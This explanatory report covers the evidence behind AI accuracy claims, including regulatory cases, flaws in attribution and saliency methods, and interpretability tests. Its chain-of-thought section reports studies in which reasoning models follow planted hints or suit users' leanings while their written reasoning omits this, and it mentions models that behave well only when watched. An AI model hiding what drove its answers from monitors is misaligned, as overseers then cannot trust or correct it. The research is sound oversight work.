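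Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In its reply, published in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the announcement misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention safety and imposed no financial penalty. Pieces also said it had spent several years developing a scale for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries because the industry has no common one.

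The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one if Pieces asks. Whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI products, it must explain what the metric means and how it was calculated. It must also make sure hospital staff understand how much they should rely on the summaries.

The definition matters because the same software can have very different error rates depending on what the company counts. If Pieces counted errors per sentence and a typical summary had 20 sentences, one severe error in 100,000 sentences would mean one in 5,000 summaries. The rate also depends on which errors the company considers severe. A company that counts only errors that could kill a patient will report a lower rate than one that counts every error that could change a treatment.

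Even with a clear definition, the claim needs a great deal of evidence. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error takes

3 ÷ (1/100,000) = 300,000

independently checked summaries without a single one. If the reviewers found one severe error, they would need about 474,000. At five minutes per summary, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers also miss things. If they catch only 80% of severe errors, the requirement rises to 375,000. The forecast of one in a million would need at least three million clean checks, three times as many summaries as Pieces was then celebrating.

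A company could save time by having a second model flag suspicious summaries for people to check. But the company would need to know how often that model misses severe errors, which requires checking summaries the model did not flag.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. That is many more than 300,000, but it counts all the summaries produced, whether or not anyone checked them. A doctor who notices an invented drug may delete it without telling anyone. Neither the attorney general's announcement nor the company's reply gives the number checked, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether the advertised rate was right. By September 2025 the total had passed 10 million documents, according to Business Wire. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about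 100 of those would contain a severe error.

### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising nationally. In a policy statement that still underlies its cases, the FTC (1984) required advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. If a seller states or implies in an advertisement that tests prove something, the seller must have those tests. A figure such as 98.3% arguably implies testing, because a reader will assume that somebody measured it.

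When an advertisement neither mentions nor implies a particular kind of evidence, the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable. It considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. An accuracy claim about summaries that doctors rely on would therefore need stronger evidence than one about a tool that suggests titles for blog posts.

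A company that guesses its software is 95% accurate and advertises that figure breaks the law, even if its first test, a year later, gives 96%. The FTC can consider the later test when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to impose, but the company still lacked evidence when it published the claim. The agency can also charge a company with making a false claim, and in that case it doesn't matter when the evidence was produced.

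### A detector tested on the wrong kind of text

Workado sold a tool that highlights sentences likely to be AI-generated, with unlimited use for $49 a month. The FTC's *Complaint* against the company quotes advertisements in which Workado claimed the tool could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado also advertised that the tool could detect text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

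Workado used a free model that it had not trained. Two students in Norway, Sivesind and Winje, built the model for their bachelor's thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, using 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They report that it classified 98.2% of abstracts correctly. They also trained a separate detector on Wikipedia introductions, which Workado did not use.

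Workado ran no tests of its own. The students had tested the model on abstracts, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text, on which the model's accuracy was 74.5% at best. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts in that test, compared with 99.7% of the AI-written abstracts.

The complaint distinguishes the detector's overall accuracy from the share of AI-written texts it catches, but an FTC press release somewhat loosely called the second figure, 53%, the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". As with Amazon's 99%, the choice of measure matters. Suppose the detector examines 1,000 non-academic texts, half of them AI-written, and that both figures come from a test with this balance. It would classify 745 correctly, catching 266 of the 500 AI-written texts and wrongly flagging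 about 21 of the 500 human ones. The complaint says the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected. That is fair, but the same description would overstate the risk to a student who had written an essay unaided, since a coin toss would wrongly flag about 250 of the 500 human texts, compared with the detector's 21.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the charge. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, which lasts 20 years, forbids it to make any claim about how well its detectors work unless it already has competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep its test data, any analysis of the errors, and its reasons for thinking that the data suits how customers will use the product. That last requirement addresses Workado's mistake. The company also had to email its subscribers to say that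 it would make no more accuracy claims "unless we can prove them".

### "Zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision's face-recognition software lets people unlock home security systems. The company advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. It also told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market, and said on its website that a photograph or video could not fool the software.

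According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, IntelliVision had no tests to support its claims about bias or its ranking, and its tests of the anti-spoofing feature were too weak for such an absolute claim. Other evidence contradicted the advertising. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST, the US standards institute, whose published results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, the algorithms were not in the top 100 on one common measure, how often the software fails to recognise the right person. The training images showed about 100,000 people, and IntelliVision had used software to make altered copies of the images. Such copies can help a system handle different lighting or angles, but they do not add new faces.

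No test could have established that the difference between groups was "zero". Suppose the software wrongly rejects 100 of 10,000 attempts by women and 100 of 10,000 by men. The measured difference is zero, but at 95% confidence one group's true rejection rate could still be almost 0.3 percentage points higher than the other's. More attempts would narrow this margin but not remove it. A seller could honestly say that the difference is below a stated limit for the groups and conditions in its test.

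"Bias" is also ambiguous. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the case but did not want it to imply that fair software must have equal error rates for every group. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, lists other possible meanings, such as whether the developers intended to discriminate or how hard they tried to avoid artificial disparities. He argued that because IntelliVision had left the word undefined, it needed evidence for every meaning that a reasonable customer might give it, including equal error rates, which its software did not have.

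The settlement, in which IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations, became final in January 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, IntelliVision may not make claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. It must record how many images and different people each test used, how it altered the images, any demographic information it collected, and anything that calls the results into question. This order also lasts 20 years.

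Both orders define good evidence partly by what professionals in the field generally accept. This standard works reasonably well for face recognition, because NIST has tested the technology for years. The standard would be harder to apply to hospital summaries if, as Pieces said, the profession has no agreed way to decide which hallucinations are severe.

### Claims without a number

These cases show that the FTC can use the federal rule against a seller with no evidence for a claim, like IntelliVision on bias, or one whose evidence is about something else, like Workado. The rule has much less effect on vague praise, because it covers objective claims and a word like "trusted" is hard to measure. Workado's advertisements also called its detector "one of the most trusted" in the industry, and the FTC quoted the phrase in its complaint but did not charge the company over it.

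"Verified" is a harder case because it suggests that somebody checked something. A company that had checked nothing would be at risk, but one with modest test records would probably have a reasonable basis for saying it had verified its product in the sense used in quality management. Under Ferguson's argument about "bias", the company could in principle need evidence for each reasonable meaning of "verified". A regulator would then have to show that ordinary customers understand the word to mean more than a test, and few of them are likely to have a mathematical proof in mind.

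Texas interprets its own law more broadly. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain that the attorney general claims the power to pursue old, obscure or subjective statements, whether or not any consumer saw or relied on them. On that reading, a word such as "trusted" could lead to a lawsuit. This might discourage empty self-praise, but a company would struggle to know in advance what evidence the state would accept for such a word.

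### The order that the FTC withdrew

In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order that had banned the company Rytr from offering its AI service for generating customer reviews. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or remove any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the first FTC action to carry out that instruction.

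The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew of such use. It also says that a tool with honest uses is not deceptive just because someone could misuse it. The law firm Hogan Lovells interprets the decision as a shift in the agency's approach to AI, in which it will require evidence of harm to consumers before calling a practice unfair.

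For accuracy claims, the change seems smaller. Nobody had accused Rytr of exaggerating what its tool could do, and the FTC said in the same order that it would continue to pursue companies that deceive customers about their AI's capabilities. It had finalised the Workado order a month after the Action Plan came out. Ferguson, who opposed the Rytr case in 2024 and was chairman when the FTC withdrew it, had backed the case against IntelliVision. Still, the review covers every past order, so an order with a 20-year term may end sooner.

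State enforcement could change too. In the same month, the White House issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The case against Pieces looks less exposed to the order than most, because Texas relied on a general law against deceptive business practices rather than one written for AI.

### Whether this kind of policing works

The rule is useful because a regulator doesn't have to test the product. To challenge Workado, the FTC needed only the advertisement and the students' published results. The rule also requires evidence from the seller, who is best placed to provide it. A hospital can hardly check 300,000 summaries before buying the software, and a subscriber to an AI detector usually has no collection of texts whose authors are known.

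Critics reply that demanding evidence in advance can suppress true and useful claims. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* gives the example of cereal advertisements with health information, which it credits with teaching the public about nutrition. The risk from wrong information was small compared with the enormous gain if it was right. The paper also argues that excessive restrictions infringe free speech. The cereal example is a good argument for accepting modest evidence when a mistake would do little harm, and the FTC's own list of factors allows for that, but the argument is much weaker when applied to software that summarises patients' records.

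Enforcement of the rule is also slow. Workado's advertisements ran from at least November 2022 to June 2024, and the final order came 14 months after they stopped. None of the three settlements included a fine, so a company might reasonably expect to gain more from an exaggerated figure than it would lose by having to withdraw it.

A seller can also avoid trouble by giving less information, because regulators can check a published error rate more easily than a claim that a product is "trusted". The Texas agreement partly addresses this by requiring Pieces to explain any figure it uses, but Pieces could still choose not to publish any figures.

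Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require more of Workado. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) praised the case but asked for independent testing of the detector. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked for independent testing, and wanted Workado to publish the detector's effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined, saying that the order already required adequate evidence for any claim the company made. Workado can therefore comply by publishing no more accuracy figures. If it does, a customer who wants one will have to find the students' results.

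## Explanations offered as grounds for trust

Pieces, Workado and IntelliVision each made performance claims to their customers. A developer can instead offer an explanation, such as scores for the patient details that most affected a dose, a chatbot's account of its reasoning, or a description of what happens inside the network. An explanation can support a claim of safety only after someone has shown that it is faithful and that safety follows from what it describes.

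### A Shapley value worked by hand

Feature attribution scores each input by its share in a model's output. The best-known tool, SHAP, bases its scores on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its average output.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to work through on paper. With its numbers rescaled into milligrams, it becomes a dosing model with two yes-or-no inputs:

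| | Over 80 | 80 or younger |
|---|---|---|
| Poor kidney function | 15 mg | 15 mg |
| Normal kidney function | 13 mg | 21 mg |

Suppose that the four kinds of patient are equally common, and that the model recommends 15 milligrams for a patient over 80 with poor kidney function. SHAP starts from the average dose given what one knows about the patient:

- nothing: 16 mg
- kidney function only: 15 mg
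- age only: 14 mg
- both: 15 mg

An input's score is the change in this average when one learns the input, averaged over the two possible orders of learning them:

kidney function: ½(15 − 16) + ½(15 − 14) = 0

age: ½(14 − 16) + ½(15 − 15) = −1

The scores add up to −1, the difference between this patient's dose and the average of 16 milligrams. SHAP attributes all of it to age and none to kidney function, even though poor kidney function is enough by itself to set the dose at 15 milligrams. A younger patient with the same kidneys would get the same dose, while a patient of the same age with normal kidneys would get 13.

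The arithmetic is correct. The scores describe averages over many patients, and a pharmacist who reads them as "what would change this dose" will look at the wrong input. Létoffé and colleagues prefer explanations that come from logic. They look for a set of inputs S, with none to spare, such that

for every x that matches this patient on S, f(x) = 15.

Here S contains only kidney function. The explanation has the same "for every x" form as the aircraft proofs, so it is faithful by construction. But somebody has to prove it, and for a large network that has the same limits as any other verification.

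The problem extends beyond toy examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and several of its rivals are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's own effect. The paper proves that for any reasonably flexible kind of model, including ordinary neural networks, two models can have identical scores but respond in opposite ways when an input rises. Someone who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling which model they have.

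That is a worst-case result, and the scores do work for simple linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets, and they quote a case of people drawing the inference that the theorem rules out. In that case, a study of clinical trials, the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the input and rerunning the model, many times if necessary.

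### Image maps and random weights

For images, attribution methods usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the network's output. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird is persuasive. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test in which a trained network's weights were replaced with random ones, starting at the output and working back until nothing it had learned remained. A map that reflects what the network learned should then look completely different. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any picture without training.

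In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images it could only guess. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as a person would expect. If the map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the network gets from scans to diagnoses.

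Two other methods, GradCAM and the plain gradient, passed both tests. The plain gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. A third method, integrated gradients, gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all correlation with the original almost at once, which a person looking at the picture would have missed.

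*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of the result, finding that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. This is a fair defence, because in a photograph of a single bird even a good map may look like an outline of the bird. But the paper concedes that nobody knows what the correct map is. Failing the test is a good reason to reject a method for a task, but passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

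### Explanations that contradict each other

Practitioners usually run more than one explanation method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

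Some of these conflicts are less alarming than they look. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that popular methods often calculate different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree. In the dosing example, SHAP's score for kidney function differs from the effect of changing the kidney reading, and both are right. This helps an expert who knows the definitions, but not a loan officer who gets a chart headed "most important factors".

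Retraining can also change the ranking even when the method stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties all at once. Suppose a lender's data contains income and debt ratio, which tend to move together. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other more on debt ratio. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and debt ratio first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so if it has no ties, it is wrong about one of them.

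The proof requires only that two such models exist, and the researchers checked it in Lean. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The Lean check did not cover their description of other people's work. They write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties.

The instability matters more for some claims than for others. A ranking that flips after retraining may still be faithful to each model, and a refused applicant only needs an explanation faithful to the model that refused the loan. But an auditor who concludes from one ranking that lending decisions depend mainly on income has learned only about a model trained from one random starting point. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties. The result is stable, but it describes the group of models rather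 than the one that refused the loan.

### Planting hints in exam questions

Language models can give their explanations in words. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. If those steps showed what determined the answer, a person or another program could read them and catch a bad decision before it took effect.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in a paper called *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put multiple-choice questions to a model twice, once plainly and once with a hint pointing to a particular option, such as B. There were six kinds of hint:

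- a remark from the user that the answer is probably B
- an earlier reply, written by the researchers, in which the model seems to have chosen B
- a black square that marks an option in ten worked examples and then marks B
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a line of grading code that accepts only B
- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer

If the model switched to the answer the hint suggested, the hint had probably caused the switch. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint and relied on it. The faithfulness score is the share of these switches for which the chain of thought did both, corrected for switches expected by chance. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful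 ones, so length and detail are poor signs of faithfulness.

Suppose that a hint sways 200 of a model's 1,000 answers, and that the model never mentions a hint it did not use. At a score of 25%, someone monitoring the model's reasoning would catch 50 of the 200. The other 150 would be among the 950 answers whose reasoning doesn't mention the hint, so the chance that one of those answers depended on it would be 16%, compared with 20% before anyone read the reasoning. At a score of 90%, the chance would be about 2%. A mention of the hint is strong evidence that the model used it at either score, but the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that it didn't unless the score is high.

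### Who does the scoring

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported.

Young's hints were more explicit, and the provider may have updated the model, but much of the difference may come from the scoring. For hints that appealed to an expert's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 53.9% of the cases faithful. A second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, rated 97.3% of the same cases faithful. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) argues that such scores are not an objective property of a model.

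*hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes another attempt to repeat the work and supports this. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, it also finds DeepSeek-R1 much more faithful than Chen and colleagues did. When the judge is Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original study, the score is close to theirs. In one case from the post, R1 worked through the law on written contracts, reached answer B, and added that the metadata confirmed it. One judge counted this as relying on the hint and the other did not, and a careful human reader could reasonably agree with either.

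Faithfulness may be a real property, since anyone can check whether a hint changed an answer by removing the hint. But there is no agreed definition of how much a text must say about the hint to count as disclosing it. A company that advertises "90% faithful reasoning" should therefore name the judge and publish the judge's instructions, just as the Texas settlement requires Pieces to explain its error rate.

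### Newer models and less obvious cues

Anthropic had written in its safety reports for several Claude models that tests of this kind no longer worked, because its newer models rarely used the hints. The LessWrong post contradicts this. It reports results for 30 models, up to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some wrong hints. Among the ten Claude models, Fable 5 followed them most. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints often and rarely mentioned them.

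This last result may not be as bad as it sounds. OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, as does Anthropic for its newer models, so the full text may mention a hint that the summary leaves out. The result is also uncertain, since an automated research system did most of the work under human direction, and the author puts the chance that the basic conclusions are right at about 85%. But outsiders see only the summary, and it omits the cause of the answer.

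Final answers omit even more. Young searched for hint-related words and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who read only that model's final answers would not know that the hint played a part.

An agent also takes in text that no user typed, such as emails and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave models clues about a user's leanings and asked for a view on topics such as a county vote about resettling refugees. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. For answers that suited the user, they measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to suit the user.

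All 15 models tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, recorded the decision in their reasoning less often when the clue came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The decision also appeared less often when a model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make it appear more often. An agent's written reasoning is therefore least informative in the cases that most resemble its daily work.

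The hint test might exaggerate the problem because it is artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary questions with no planted hints. It reports that models sometimes give the same answer to two questions even though the two answers contradict each other, with a different argument for each, so at least one of the arguments cannot be the real reason for the answer.

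Other results are more encouraging. The LessWrong post finds that all 30 models disclose wrong hints more often than right ones. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints, which matter most for monitoring, 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that a chain of thought can be a useful warning signal even if it is an incomplete record. That is a good reason to read the reasoning, but a weak basis for calling a system safe because its reasoning looks fine.

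### Reading a network and intervening in it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid the problem by examining the network's internal numbers. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a message describes an emergency. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

The toy network from the aircraft proofs can illustrate the difference. Add a third unit whose output the network multiplies by zero:

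y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + 0 × ReLU(a)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the third unit holds 0.9, so a probe could read the value of a from it perfectly. But if an engineer forces that unit to zero, y is still 0.7, whereas forcing the first unit to zero changes y to 0. Causal interventions like these can test an interpretation on which some internal quantity produces an output. If the interpretation is correct, changing the quantity should change the output in the predicted way, and changing something random to the same extent should not.

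Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, applied such tests to medical triage. They gave two language models 400 short patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, recommended urgent action in 65 of the 144 (45%). A probe on its internal numbers separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%. The researchers describe the difference as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

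The figure is now often cited as evidence, but it is the difference between two unlike measures. The 45% is the share of hazards flagged in the model's replies. The 98.2% is the probability that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. On accuracy, the probe scores 96% and the replies score 70%, a gap of 26 points. The study also searched the replies for fixed phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the share of hazards flagged rises to 73%, and the gap as originally calculated shrinks to 25 points.

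The probe may also have scored well by distinguishing cases written for the study from real patient messages. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe using only this distinction would have been right 80% of the time. A probe on the first of the network's 28 layers scored 96% on the ranking measure, which suggests that much of the signal was in the wording of the messages. Scores for the doctor-written cases alone would help show how much of the gap is real.

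The interventions are the more valuable part of the study. The researchers tried to correct the missed hazards using what they had found inside the models, and counted how many correct detections they lost in doing so.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
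| Raising 20 hazard-linked features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing Qwen's internal state towards that of its correct detections, at full strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The third row is the most instructive. A statistical search had linked 3,695 internal features to hazardous cases, and a developer could have presented the list as an explanation of how the model recognises danger. But fixing the 20 strongest features at the levels typical of correct detections changed none of these results. Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers compensated. The features may also have been poor, since the researchers extracted them from only 400 cases.

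The last row shows a real effect, which would raise the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 of 144, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could compare it with a random push of the same strength. The count covers only hazardous cases, so it would not show whether the push caused more false alarms. Results from two small models on a single task cannot show that such methods fail in general, but they do show that a developer who claims to understand a mechanism should be able to change it and predict the result.

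### The open-box argument

Even a correct account of a system's mechanism might not be a reason to deploy it. Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a model's internals is relevant, and call this the open-box principle. They call it the open-box fallacy to make such evidence the decisive condition for deployment, and hold that understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for deploying it.

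Trust doesn't require understanding a system's mechanism where people can check the outputs independently. A proof checker can accept a compression program without anyone understanding the language model that wrote it. Understanding the mechanism is also insufficient, because a deployment can fail for unrelated reasons. Anyone can fully understand a two-input dosing table, but a hospital could still use it on children, fail to notice that its patients had changed, or make nobody responsible for withdrawing it.

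Konrad and colleagues compare AI with surgery, where nobody asks for a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting her operate. Hospitals rely instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of results, liability and the power to revoke a licence. Konrad and colleagues would require something similar for each use of an AI system. A system would have to meet all six of their requirements, which include monitoring and a way to appeal, and strength in one could not make up for the lack of another. They say the use of AI in medicine already falls short of this standard, citing a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 62 had documents that included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

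The 53-point gap is used as evidence that understanding does not bring control. The argument doesn't depend on that number, because the failed interventions support the same point and the logical distinction between understanding and control needs no experiment. The comparison with surgeons is weaker. A hospital can question a surgeon about an operation, and examiners have long experience of how human judgement fails. A surgeon's bad habit also affects only one operating theatre, while a model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of hospitals on the same day. Inspecting internal workings is therefore more useful for a model than for a surgeon.

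Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's internals might be the most direct way to find out whether it had learned to pursue a hidden aim and to behave well whenever it was being watched. They still deny that inspection should be required for every deployment. That seems right for a tool that summarises invoices, but for a very capable agent, a hidden aim may be the risk that matters most.

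### Finding faults and contesting decisions

The strongest argument for explanations is that they help people find faults. Suppose a network detects a lung disease from X-rays, and a saliency map highlights a hospital's watermark in the corner. The map may be wrong, for the reasons above, but it gives an engineer something to test. She can cover the watermark on 500 X-rays and run the network again. If the diagnoses change, she has found a spurious cue, a feature that happened to accompany the disease in the training data but has no medical meaning. A test set from the same hospital might never have exposed this fault, because its X-rays would have had the same watermark.

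In this use the explanation doesn't need to be reliable, because the second run supplies the evidence. But a map with no suspicious highlights is poor evidence that the network uses no spurious cues. An explanation method can therefore be good for choosing tests without being able to replace them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes roughly this standard for the field, judging work by whether an insight leads to a concrete decision outside interpretability research and whether anyone has validated it.

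Basu and colleagues suggest a use of this kind for their probe, which could run beside the triage model and send cases to a nurse when it detects a hazard that the reply ignores. The hospital would need ordinary testing to find out how many hazards the probe misses on its own patients, but it would not need to establish whether the model "knows" about them.

Explanations also give people grounds to contest a decision, which a crash rate or an accuracy figure cannot do. American credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. If the reason is a debt ratio of 45%, an applicant whose ratio is really 30% can prove the mistake. The reason has to be faithful, because an applicant who gets a plausible but wrong one may spend a year paying off debt and be refused again. A lender can reduce that risk by changing the debt ratio in the application, running the model again and reporting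 whether the decision changes. Konrad and colleagues observe that this gives people something to challenge without anyone examining the model's internals.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations added afterwards. As Basu and colleagues summarise her position, such decisions need models that are interpretable in themselves. The dosing table is an extreme example of such a model, because it is its own explanation and no question of faithfulness arises. A nurse can completely prove that no dose exceeds 21 milligrams by reading the table's four numbers, without using a verifier.

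The usual objection to Rudin's advice is that simple models are less accurate, and Krishna and colleagues note that complex ones often do better. The difference in accuracy varies. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and Wisconsin's highest court has allowed judges to consider its scores, with cautions. Konrad and colleagues cite research that found COMPAS did no better than a model with two inputs. Where a readable model performs as well as a secret one, it is hard to see what a court gains from the secret one. Nobody has a readable model that small that can interpret an X-ray or hold a conversation, so Rudin's advice works best for decisions based on a few facts.

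Some developers now claim the same advantage for much larger systems. Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B, the other model in the triage study, as the first inherently interpretable language model. It passes its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can inspect and adjust. But Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept values were close to zero, and that adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones. In this task, the output seems to have depended mostly on something other than the named concepts.

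People can also put too much trust in a model that really is simple. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

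## What the EU AI Act asks providers to show

The European Union's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), will require companies to test, document and explain some AI systems, but it does not require a mathematical proof. Its most detailed duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including models that assess whether a person is creditworthy.

If a software company sells a credit-scoring model to banks, the company is the provider under the Act and each bank that uses the model is a deployer. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. They will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, so no provider has yet had to produce the evidence they require.

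### A threshold that the provider chooses

Article 9 covers risk management and testing. The company must identify foreseeable risks, such as refusing loans to people who would have repaid them, and reduce those risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The European Commission's *Article 9*, part of an official online guide to the Act, uses this wording without specifying who makes the judgement. Initially, the company will. Before selling the model, the company must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Article 9 therefore requires test results and the company's own judgement about them.

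Suppose the company decides in advance that the model must flag at least 55% of borrowers who later default, at 95% confidence. It runs the model on 10,000 past loans, 500 of which ended in default, and the model flags 300 of those 500. That is 60%, with a lower confidence limit of about 56%, so the model passes. If the data had contained only 50 defaults and the model had flagged 30, the share would still be 60%, but the lower limit would be below 50%, so the model would fail.

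Fixing the threshold before the test prevents the company from lowering it after seeing a bad result. But the Act does not specify what the threshold should be, so a company that chose 30% could also comply if it could defend that figure as appropriate. The test also cannot show how many refused applicants would have repaid, because the data on past loans cover only people whom a lender accepted.

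The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures. It requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In the instructions for use, the company must state the model's accuracy and the metrics it used, so it cannot avoid scrutiny by publishing no figure, as an American seller can.

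The choice of metric still matters. If the model in the same test wrongly flags 700 of the 9,500 borrowers who repaid, it has classified 9,100 of the 10,000 correctly, an accuracy of 91%. A model that approved everybody would be 95% accurate but useless to a bank, because it would identify no defaulters. Under *Recital 74*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should give performance figures without "misleading statements". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties.

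On robustness, the model must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It must also resist manipulation, for instance by an applicant who has learned which false entries raise a score. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One practical difficulty is that "as resilient as possible" does not specify how much testing is enough.

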